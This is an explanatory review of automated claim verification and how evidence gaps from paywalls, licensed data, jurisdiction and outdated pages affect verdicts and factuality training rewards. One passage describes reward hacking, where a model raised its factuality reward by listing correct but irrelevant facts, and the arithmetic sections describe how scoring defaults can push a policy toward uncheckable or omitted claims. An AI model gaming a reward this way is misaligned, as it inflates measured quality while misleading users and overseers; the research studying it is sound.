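# Evidence gaps in medicine, finance and law for automated claim verification

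## How automated claim verification works and where evidence runs out

Automated claim verification checks the facts in long texts that language models write. A program called a claim verifier splits an answer into single statements, looks for evidence on each, and returns a verdict on each. Researchers built the first claim verifiers to compare models. Developers now also use the verdicts in training as the reward, a score for how good the model's answer was.

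Automated claim verification depends on evidence that the verifier can access. The open web is usually enough to check an actor's filmography. In medicine, finance and law, the document that would settle a claim is often behind a paywall or in a licensed database, applies in only one country, or has recently changed. The claim is then unresolved, meaning that the evidence found neither supports nor refutes it, and the system's designer has to decide how to score it.

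### One answer through the pipeline

In an invented example, a patient asks a model about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and it replies: "Metformin lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases, and it usually causes weight gain. Long-term use can lead to vitamin B12 deficiency, which affects about one user in five after ten years."

The verifier first splits this into atomic claims, each stating one fact that it can check separately. The four claims here concern the liver, the weight gain, the link to B12 deficiency, and the one-in-five figure. The verifier replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to, because a search for "it usually causes weight gain" would return nothing useful. Splitting this finely is worthwhile because many sentences mix supported facts with unsupported ones. In *FActScore*, which established the approach, Min, Krishna and colleagues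 (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence and found this mix in 40% of sentences. However, *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical chatbot answers, reports different factuality scores for the same answers under different splitting methods, partly because a method that extracts fewer claims divides by a smaller number.

Next, a search-augmented verifier, which looks for evidence while it works, turns each claim into one or more search queries. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a recent system that writes two queries per claim and sends them to five search engines at once. The results are mostly snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. A language model then compares the claim with the snippets and gives a verdict. In the metformin example, it finds the liver claim and the B12 link supported and the weight-gain claim refuted. If several snippets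 confirm the link to deficiency but none gives a rate after ten years, the one-in-five figure remains unresolved.

Checking claims this way is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that the average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, and that one widely used verifier needs roughly 60 model calls and searches and about 100 seconds to check it. That is too long for a training run that needs many thousands of verdicts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut the time to below five seconds by running the steps in parallel, and then used the verdicts as a reward. The core of their reward is F/(T+1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. They combined it with a term for relevance because rewarding accuracy alone invites reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the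 quality it should measure falls or stays the same. In an early experiment, for example, their model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling Wildes an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

The last step is to update the policy, the model being trained. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each question, subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's own, and adjusted the model so that above-average answers became more likely. The metformin reply has two supported claims out of four and earns 2/5, or 0.40, on the core term. Another answer in the group with the same text but without the one-in-five figure would earn 2/4, or 0.50. The update therefore favours leaving the figure out, whether or not it is true.

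Researchers disagree about how well such training works. Chen and colleagues report that the average share of supported claims across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five factuality training methods, including Chen's, and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on a common benchmark. However, they ran Chen's method for only a tenth of the original training steps, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

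### What the founding methods do with an empty search

The verifier ranked the metformin figure below a related claim because it put "no evidence found" in the same class as "wrong". This practice dates from the beginning of the field.

FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia and labeled each claim supported or not supported, after dropping claims irrelevant to the question. Min and colleagues stated that they measured support by a given source, not truth. When a model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, the claim counted as not supported because his Wikipedia page mentions no donations. This has some logic, since a long encyclopedia entry would probably mention donations, but it fails easily. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly states that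 Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because Flaherty's page doesn't confirm it, although the film's page does.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google results and by default searches five times per claim. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists its labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. There is no separate label for a claim on which the search finds nothing, so it is labelled "unsupported". The wider search helps. When Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims, SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.48%, against 69.97% for FActScore.

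*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) came closest to separating the two kinds of failure. It defined three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Annotators labeled 320 claims by hand from the search results, marking 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. The evidence contradicted one in sixteen of the 144 claims in that class. Chen's training reward uses VeriScore's counts, so it also treats contradicted and inconclusive claims alike.

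### Five reasons for missing evidence

Paywalls are the most familiar obstacle. A paper on metformin might report the ten-year rate of B12 deficiency in a table that readers must pay the publisher to see, while its free abstract covers only blood sugar.

Proprietary data is a harder version of the same problem, because the owner decides who may use it and on what terms. Commercial data vendors collect analysts' forecasts of company earnings and license the consensus figure to subscribers. A claim that a firm beat the consensus by two cents depends on that figure, and a verifier can at best find a news report that repeats it.

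When laws differ by jurisdiction, the problem is often too much evidence. "A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days" is right in California but wrong in New York, where the limit is 14 days. If the claim leaves out the state, the verdict depends on which state's law ranks higher in the search results, and Fang and Mackenzie note that search results can vary with the place and time of the search.

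Recent changes cause a similar problem. The US tax authority regularly adjusts the limit on contributions to workplace retirement accounts, and pages with last year's figure stay online. Professional databases can also be out of date. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) warns that its own reference verdicts can lag because they rely on curated databases that take time to update.

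Sometimes there is no source at all. VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned the two together. Song and colleagues report that even an extensive search found nothing for or against one of their examples of an unsupported claim.

Any of these can leave the verifier with snippets that are related to the topic but don't settle the claim. These cases should still be treated differently. When the obstacle is payment, ownership, place or date, a source exists outside the collection that the verifier can search. This is a coverage gap, and a doctor or lawyer with the right subscription could close it in minutes. When no source exists, there is a fair chance that the model made the claim up, so it is reasonable to give the claim a lower score. A verifier that knows only that its search found no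 evidence that settles the claim has to give both cases the same score.

### What an unresolved claim earns

A little arithmetic shows what that score does. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, c the chance that reachable evidence settles it correctly, and u the score of an unresolved claim. A claim that the evidence settles earns 1 if true and 0 if false, so the expected score is

c·p + (1−c)·u

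The lenient default, u=1, scores an unresolved claim as if it were correct, and the strict default, u=0, scores it as if it were wrong. Binary RAR, a reward that accepts every claim it cannot contradict, is lenient, while the training of Baichuan-M3, a medical model, treated unresolved claims as errors. *Nomad* (2026), which scores research reports by their citations, uses a value in between, giving a claim 0.25 when the system can retrieve none of the cited content.

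| Claim | p | c | u=1 | u=0 | u=0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, hard to check | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Well documented | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.835 |
| Certainly true, hard to check | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

Under the lenient default, the coin flip scores higher than the well-documented claim (0.95 to 0.91) because a false statement loses points only if a web page refutes it. The strict default ranks those two correctly but gives a certainly true claim, in the last row, only 0.10 because its source is out of reach. More generally, making a claim easier to check changes its expected score in proportion to p−u. With u=1 this never raises the score, so a policy can gain by shifting towards claims that nobody can look up, while with u=0 it never lowers the score, and a policy can gain by repeating what the open web already documents. An intermediate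 u weakens both effects, but in the table a certainly true claim still scores less than half as much as a well-documented one that is wrong one time in ten.

The usual argument for strictness is that the burden of proof lies with the claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* treats every claim as not accepted by default and compares this to a statistical test, which keeps the null hypothesis unless the data reject it. This rule works well for deciding what to believe, but less well for a training reward, where withholding acceptance has the same numerical effect as finding an error. The paper avoids this problem in its own labels by keeping a separate "uncertain" verdict.

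The third treatment is to exclude unresolved claims and compute the score from the rest. In the metformin example that leaves two supported claims out of three, so the core of Chen's reward becomes 2/4, or 0.50, the same as for the sibling that left the figure out. The lenient default would give 3/5, or 0.60, which would reward including it. Exclusion is neutral for a single answer like this one, but it doesn't deter guessing much. If an answer has nine supported claims, for a score of 1.0, and the policy adds the coin-flip claim from the table, the expected share of supported claims falls to 0.905 under the strict default. Under exclusion it falls only to 0.995, exactly as under the lenient default, because the extra claim is dropped from the count in nine cases out of ten.

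Excluding unresolved claims and accepting them also give similar scores on real data when refutations are rare. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. Strict scoring gives the model 68%, lenient scoring about 99%, and exclusion about 98% (an approximation, because the published figures are averages per article).

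Exclusion can also happen one step later, at the policy update. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that accepts a proposed update, sends it to a second verifier, or abstains, which leaves the model unchanged. With a small model on school-level maths problems, the filter accepted 41% of the proposed updates, and about 7% of those pushed the model in the wrong direction. Calibrating the filter takes a batch of correct verdicts, which are easy to get for arithmetic but would require buying the papers first for paywalled medicine.

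Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, go further and let the policy learn only from refuted answers, treating the rest as unlabelled. This worked well on programming contests, where the available tests catch about nine in ten wrong programs. For their smaller model, the share of problems with at least one correct program in sixteen attempts rose from 41.2% to 50.5%. On olympiad mathematics, a language model checked the answers and caught only about one in eight wrong ones, and the same measure rose from 73.8% to 75.3%. Factual claims look more like the olympiad case, since evidence contradicted only nine of VeriScore's 320 claims, so the policy would have little to learn from.

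The formula does not account for verdicts that are confidently wrong, such as one based on last year's contribution limit or another state's deposit rule. It also uses the same c for true and false claims, although people write about things that happened far more often than they deny things that didn't. If false claims are harder to settle, the lenient default favors them more than the table suggests. Finally, the formula scores claims one at a time, whereas real rewards score whole answers and often increase with length. Amatya and colleagues point out that F/(T+1) rises with the number of claims even when the share of supported ones stays fixed.

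The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises unresolved claims, because u applies only when it does. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models to search for evidence and answer "support", "refute" or "not enough info", and found that the larger models tended to give a definite verdict when they should have answered "not enough info". For a verifier like that, the designer's choice of u matters less than whether the model guesses "support" or "refute".

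## Which verdict verifiers give when the evidence is withheld

Researchers test which way a verifier guesses by taking claims with known answers, removing the evidence that decides them, and recording the verdicts. The right response is to abstain, or decline to decide. How often verifiers abstain depends heavily on what the researchers leave in place of the missing evidence.

### Passages written for other claims

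*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into questions and answers. A language model, called the judge, read the evidence and gave a verdict. In the normal condition, it received the answers for the claim mixed with some written for other claims. In the withheld condition, it received only answers written for other claims, usually eight, which a program chose because they shared words with the claim. The judge could not search for more evidence.

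Pavlíček and colleagues tested two single judges, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two versions of a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations for or against the claim, an auditor states what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it, and code derives the verdict.

| System | Decided (of 300) | Refuted | Supported | Matched the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
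| 9B judge | 43 | 32 | 11 | 27 (63%) |
| 27B judge | 21 | 14 | 7 | 17 (81%) |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 | 25 | 13 | 28 (74%) |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 25 | 18 | 7 | 19 (76%) |

All four systems left most claims undecided. The sample has 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence, so a random "supported" or "refuted" verdict would match the label 35% of the time. When the systems did decide, they were right about twice that often. Some of the supposedly unrelated passages probably bore on the claim, and a model can also remember an answer from its training. The 9B judge decided 43 claims, and it gave 33 of them the same verdict when it had the real evidence. For these reasons, Pavlíček and colleagues do not count a "supported" or "refuted" verdict here as an error.

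Some verdicts had no basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the packet included a passage identifying a prank website called React 365 as the source of a different story. The passage and the claim had only the number 365 in common. Both proposing roles in the 9B Tribunal quoted the passage as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the code issued the verdict "refuted". The 27B auditor found no connection, and that hearing ended in abstention.

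The 9B judge refuted 32 claims and supported 11. There were equal numbers of true and false claims, so a surplus of false claims can't explain the difference, and a split this uneven would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. The larger judge's 14–7 split could easily be chance. The 9B result is still weak evidence that a judge tends to refute claims when the evidence is withheld, because most of its 43 verdicts were correct and the published counts don't show how many of the 16 wrong ones were refutations. Also, about three in five claims in the full dataset are false, so the borrowed passages probably contained a lot of debunking material.

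The larger judge (27B) abstained more than the smaller one (9B), whereas He and colleagues found that their larger models were more likely to commit to a verdict. Its caution also lowered its accuracy when the packet contained the real evidence. It was right on 156 of the 300 claims, against 186 for the smaller judge, and it answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentence but left out the names, so the 27B judge abstained, while the 9B judge accepted the match. A reward with a strict default would score all 59 abstentions as errors, even though the annotators' evidence was in the packet.

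Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed mainly in how readily they decided, and did not reliably tell the two conditions apart. The prompt may have contributed, since they developed it with the 9B model. They also ran compressed models with reasoning switched off, so the numbers may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Passages on the right subject

Passages about other stories are an easy test because most are obviously irrelevant. In a real coverage gap, some material on the right subject is usually still available, such as the abstract of a paywalled paper. A second study from the same group, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that situation.

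The researchers tested a 9B judge on 65 claims for which annotators had found too little information in Wikipedia. They first gave the judge small collections of passages. For 39 of the claims, the collection held nothing on the subject, and the judge abstained on all but one. For the other 26, the collection held sentences that belonged to a related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong. The researchers then let the system search all of Wikipedia, where it could find pages on the subject. The judge now answered "not enough information" on only 14 of the 65 claims. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" and three were technical failures.

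Some of those 48 verdicts may be right, since annotators can overlook a sentence that settles a claim. Still, correct abstentions dropped sharply, from 38 in 39 to 14 in 65. The second figure is probably the better guide to coverage gaps in medicine, finance and law.

### A missing holding in a legal test

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested the same problem in law. When an American court cites an earlier case, it often briefly states in brackets what that case decided, which is called the holding. In the CaseHOLD dataset, the holding is hidden and a model has to choose it from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every item also had a sixth option for when none of the listed holdings was right.

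In one altered item, a court cited *In re Bernal* while refusing to introduce a remedy that looked better in hindsight. All six generative models chose the substitute holding, which was about remedies that a party had sought too late. Three of the four "decision models" (language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text) correctly chose "none".

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
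|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

The six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so in 30%, but it also rejected the correct holding about one time in four. Because decision models return probabilities, a user can adjust the threshold for "none" to reduce one error, but this increases the other. At Gemini's rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider would catch 57.7% of the missing holdings, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

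The typical error in this test is to accept a wrong authority, whereas the judges on AVeriTeC mostly abstained. The format probably explains part of the difference. Having to choose among five plausible holdings favors acceptance more than checking a single statement does, and Demir asked for the holding that the court gave, which implies that it was listed. Demir tried only one prompt for each kind of model.

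Requiring two models to agree reduced wrong answers but increased unnecessary reviews. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of the items Demir kept for this comparison. The rate fell to 9.4% when Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and sent every disagreement to a person. Unnecessary reviews, where the correct holding had been on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct outcomes barely changed (78.5% to 78.0%), because sending an item to a person counts as correct when its holding is missing from the list.

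The rule avoids 9.0 wrong citations per hundred items and adds 9.7 reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. For a lawyer who could face sanctions, it clearly is. A training run usually has no person to review the disagreements, so they would become unresolved claims, and the developer would again have to choose a score for them.

Demir notes that swapping holdings creates only one kind of evidence gap. Other gaps occur when a cited case has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or doesn't exist. A real case may also be missing from CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, so a checker may wrongly flag it as invented.

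### Two written rules for an empty search

A developer can tell the judge what to do when the evidence is silent, and two recent systems give opposite instructions.

In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski instruct the judge not to refute a claim just because the evidence does not mention it. In their prompt's example, evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it was founded in 1920, but evidence that mentions only its location and art programs is "insufficient". They added the rule because a judge without it tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction and so labels too many claims false. Even with the rule, this remained the weakest point. A human annotator who checked verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the refutations.

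ProClaim, the system in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, counts a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. In the second case, the verdict is, in the paper's words, "not a metaphysical assertion that the claim is false". The "uncertain" verdict covers only claims that relevant evidence addresses but does not resolve.

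The choice of rule can change a study's main result. If one Wikipedia article counted as a thorough search, ProClaim's rule could turn LLMpedia's unresolved claims into refutations and raise the refuted share from 1.2% to as much as 31.7%, with the same articles and evidence.

ProClaim's rule depends on a thorough search, and the paper's own tests show how a model errs without one. On 406 claims from molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the expert label 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search. In both settings it refuted too many claims because it found no explicit support for them.

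A more extreme example comes from 85 nuclear physics claims, each stating that some atomic nucleus has an isomeric state, an excited form that lasts unusually long. Of these claims, 77 are true. FIRE, a verifier that searches step by step, matched the label on 8% of the claims and abstained on 12%. At most eight of the remaining 68 or so can be false, so unless some runs failed, FIRE refuted about 60 or more real states. OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, abstained on 98% of the claims, although it used the same language model, label definitions and search service. The verdict evidently depends a great deal on other parts of the system, including how each one searches and phrases the question.

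### When silence is evidence

Neither rule is right for every source. Sometimes a missing record settles the question. For example, if a person's name is not on the complete list of people aboard a ship, that person was not aboard.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give two conditions for concluding that something doesn't exist because a source doesn't list it. The source must be complete for some range of things, and that range must include everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the phrase doesn't appear in the titles shown. If these come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top twenty search results, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if they come from a complete index of the main track only, because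 such a paper might have been in another track. The same reasoning applies to a list of conditions under which a drug is unsafe, or a list of exceptions to a legal rule.

A search of the open web never meets the first condition. Silence can still lower the probability of a claim, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let p again be the chance that the claim is true, t the chance that the search finds support if it is true, and r the chance that it finds a contradiction if it is false. After a search that finds neither, the chance that the claim is true is

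p(1−t) / [p(1−t) + (1−p)(1−r)]

If t and r are equal, the result is p, so an empty search is not evidence either way. An empty search counts against a claim only to the extent that true claims are easier to confirm than false ones are to refute. For a claim with p = 0.8 and r = 0.1, it lowers the probability to 0.18 if the subject is so well covered that t = 0.95, but only to 0.76 if most of the relevant papers are behind paywalls and t = 0.3. Min's two conditions describe the limiting case, in which t is 1 and an empty search rules the claim out.

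So ProClaim's rule is reasonable where t is high, and LLMpedia's is safer where t is low. The number of searches is a poor measure of t, because if the index lacks the paper, a hundred queries are no more likely to find it than one.

Models do not reliably distinguish "no" from "unknown" unless the prompt explains the rule for choosing between them. Min and colleagues built pairs of synthetic examples with the same question and facts that differed only in whether the source was complete. When the source did not cover the question and the prompt did not explain the rule, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that it was incomplete. Even with the rule in the prompt, none of the three correctly answered "unknown" in more than 28% of those cases.

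### Abstentions that come from the surrounding program

A final verdict of "not enough information" can come from the judge or from validation rules, the program code that many systems use to check the judge's answer and that can overturn it. In a study of fact-checking errors, Pavlíček and colleagues traced 34 claims that the reference data labelled true or false but that ended as "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

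The system had four such rules. A definite verdict needed at least one passage that the judge had marked as pointing to that verdict. A "supported" verdict also needed the judge to report that the evidence covered the whole claim. A verdict of conflicting evidence needed passages on both sides. If the claim contained a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the evidence established who made the statement and when. Any verdict that failed a rule became "not enough information".

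One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the mismatch using the first rule and replaced the verdict with an abstention rather than correcting it to "refuted".

The check on reporting words did the most harm, blocking ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. The program applied it to the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria goes to states, because it treated "states" as a verb. Together, the rules reduced correct verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65 out of 100. They had almost no net effect on the simpler Wikipedia claims.

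LLMpedia's program similarly changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. In the withheld-evidence study, six versions of the Tribunal had three figures of about 8% to 11% that could refute the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, but all six abstained. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe in detail, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the comparison because the claim did not specify a year.

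Judges usually still account for more abstentions than the rules do. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence for 215 true or false claims, the number of final abstentions ranged from 17 to 82 per judge. Of the 476 in total, 391 came from the judges and 85 from the rules. Many of the judges' own abstentions may reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. For example, the 9B judge did not accept that describing a film as science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film.

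A reward based only on the final label doesn't show what caused the abstention. Under a strict default, the policy would lose points for a correct claim that a rule had blocked, and it could gain points by avoiding words like "declared", even though avoiding them has nothing to do with accuracy.

### How far a developer can change the default

Training can greatly change how often a model abstains. Before training on the legal task, the small model Qwen3-8B chose "none" for 58.1% of the items that had a correct holding, and picked a wrong holding for 21.8% of the items without a correct one. After Demir trained it on 10,000 examples with the correct answers, needless abstentions fell to 7.2%, but wrong picks rose to 38.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the model had become more likely to pick a wrong holding when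 no correct one was available.

Instructions also have a large effect that varies by model. When Min and colleagues stated the rule about complete sources and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemma's rate of unjustified "no" answers fell from 76.0% to 24.8%, and Haiku's from 40.8% to 12.4%. Other prompts mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. Asking Qwen3.5-9B to check its own answer under the same rule reduced its unjustified "no" answers to 8.8%, but it then answered "unknown" in 42.3% of cases where "no" was correct.

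Verifiers therefore don't share a default verdict. The kind of material left in the search results affects the verdict at least as much as model size does, and with the same written definitions, one system can refute claims en masse while another abstains on nearly all of them. A developer has to measure both kinds of error on claims from the intended field, with the deciding source removed and the related material left in.

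Good instructions are most likely to work when the limits of a source are visible. Min and colleagues also tested real drug labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models correctly treated one subsection of a label's warnings as only part of the section every time. When the same prompt was used on real lists of paper titles with some entries silently removed, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 66.5% of cases, Haiku in 27.8% and Gemma in 3.4%. Search results are more like those shortened lists, because nothing in them shows which documents the search engine could not reach.

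## Medical claims checked against abstracts because the paper is paywalled

A search for evidence on a medical claim usually finds an abstract, the summary of a few hundred words at the start of a research paper, rather than the full text. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, shows abstracts for free and links to the publisher for the rest. How much paywalls harm the verdicts depends on how often the full text is unavailable and how often the abstract is a poor substitute for it.

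### How often a verifier can get the full paper

Four recent projects give figures. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) is a similar tool for peer reviewers. *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) summarises what published experiments have established about each human gene. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test set built from the studies behind 100 systematic reviews, in which experts pool the available studies on a medical question.

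| Project | Papers sought | Full text obtained | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSciVerify | 412 papers from a biomedical benchmark | 80.8% | PubMed Central (a free archive of full papers), then a web search |
| Ref Verifier, all fields | 992 references cited in 23 papers | 57.6% | Open-access databases, then Google Scholar |
| Ref Verifier, biomedicine | 458 of those references | 35% | The same |
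| Affinage | Papers cited for 100 genes | about 46% | PubMed Central and two other open-access services |
| MedEvidence | 329 clinical studies | 35% | Openly licensed articles only |

Abstracts are much easier to get than full texts. DeepSciVerify obtained abstracts for 94.9% of its 412 papers, and it found either an abstract or a full text for all but five.

The references' field and age explain much of the variation in the table. Ref Verifier obtained 86% of the references in computer science and in physics, where authors routinely post free drafts, but 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Across all fields, it obtained 90% of the references from 2020 to 2022 and 45% of those from before 2015.

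How often a tool finds the full text also depends on where it searches. Adding two repositories, Europe PMC and CORE, raised Ref Verifier's rate in biomedicine from 21% to 35%. DeepSciVerify found 80 of its 333 full texts by having a language model search the web after the archive searches had failed. Without that step, its rate would have been 61%.

The projects also count full texts differently. DeepSciVerify accepts any document of at least 1,500 characters that isn't a correction or retraction notice. A long abstract can meet that standard, so 80.8% may be too high. Ref Verifier checks the title of each download, and an audit found that 93% of the downloads were the right paper. MedEvidence includes only full texts whose licence allows redistribution, which excludes many papers that anyone can read online.

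Mocan and colleagues found that paywalls explained only some of their tool's failed downloads. Of the 421 references it could not obtain, 231 (54.9%) had no free copy anywhere, 113 had a free copy that the tool missed, and 77 had no identifier to look up. Paywalls therefore blocked about 23% of all the references, and better searching could have recovered at least 11%.

Some websites also block software but not people. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention a particular weather pattern. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site blocked automated requests from Claude Code, a coding agent, which found none of the society's 11 articles. The site didn't block Codex, a rival agent, which found eight. With a university library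 login, Codex's total rose from 42 of the 102 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. The study covers meteorology, and the task was finding papers rather than judging claims, but it shows how much a subscription can change what the same model can find.

### What US public-access rules cover

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's medical research, requires its researchers to deposit the accepted version of each paper in PubMed Central. Publishers could previously delay the free copy by up to 12 months. In a White House memo, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, Nelson (2022) recommended that all federal agencies end such delays by the end of 2025, and the NIH has done so. Ryus and Melnick (2026) describe the change in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* and warn that publishing fees may now shut out researchers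 who cannot pay them.

Polzak and colleagues write that all federally funded research must be free to read from 2025. This is a slight overstatement, since the memo is guidance and each agency sets its own policy. The NIH policy covers manuscripts that journals have accepted since July 2025. It doesn't cover older papers or trials funded by drug companies or foreign governments. Marcum (2026) writes in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints* that even some papers by the NIH's own staff, which have no copyright in the United States, end up behind paywalls.

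On 3 December 2026 the NIH (2026) announced that it would soon propose a further rule requiring all the researchers it supports to share their results as preprints, which are drafts that have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints are currently optional. The rule would give verifiers free versions of more papers, and of some studies that no journal ever publishes. However, a preprint can differ from the final paper, so verifiers would sometimes check claims against figures that the researchers later corrected.

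Medicine relies on trials long after they are published, so these rules will close the gap slowly. For the next several years, a verifier that works from free sources will have to judge many clinical claims from the abstract.

### What the abstract leaves out

Journals limit the length of abstracts, so researchers use them for the main result. Results for patient subgroups, less common side effects, dose adjustments and the handling of missing data usually appear only in the body of the paper or its supplements. Polzak and colleagues encountered this problem when they turned the conclusions of systematic reviews into test questions. They kept a question only if the available texts gave enough numbers to answer it, and they most often dropped questions because the abstracts left out the outcome or mentioned it without clear statistics.

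In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often abstracts contain enough to support claims about *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. Curators of a public database write short statements about its genes and cite a paper for each. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the abstract supported the statement in 1,857 pairs of statement and cited paper. The abstract supported the statement in detail in 44% of pairs, supported only its core in 35%, and was insufficient in 21%. For example, one statement is that the activity of the gene *pkaC* peaks at 20 hours of development, but the abstract of the cited paper describes the study in broad terms and doesn't include the timing.

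These figures give a rough estimate of how many detailed claims stay unresolved. If 44% of them can be settled from the abstract and the verifier has the full text for 35% of the rest, about 36% stay unresolved. If it has the full text for 81% of the rest, about 11% do. The estimate uses statements from an amoeba database in place of medical claims, and it assumes that the verifier reads everything correctly. A chatbot's answer to a patient is also less detailed than a curator's note. Still, the estimate suggests that under a strict default a policy could lose points on a sizeable share of its true and specific medical statements.

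Abstracts also tend to sound more certain than the papers they summarise. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each paper states its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of eight journals, and the abstract had the highest in *Healthcare* (2,955 papers). Thelwall did not check the ratings against human readers, reasoning that the question is how a language model interprets the wording. That is reasonable here, because a verifier also uses a language model as its judge. However, all eight journals belong to one publisher, and Thelwall used only one model.

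### A trial whose abstract suggests the wrong answer

In one question, Polzak and colleagues asked 24 models whether people with Parkinson's disease had higher, lower or the same fatigue on methylphenidate, a stimulant, compared with placebo. They pointed the models to the one trial behind a systematic review's answer. The trial's abstract reports that fatigue scores fell significantly with methylphenidate and by a smaller, non-significant amount with placebo, but it gives no figures for the placebo group. The review had found no difference, but none of the 24 models gave that answer. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model in the study, answered that fatigue was lower with the drug.

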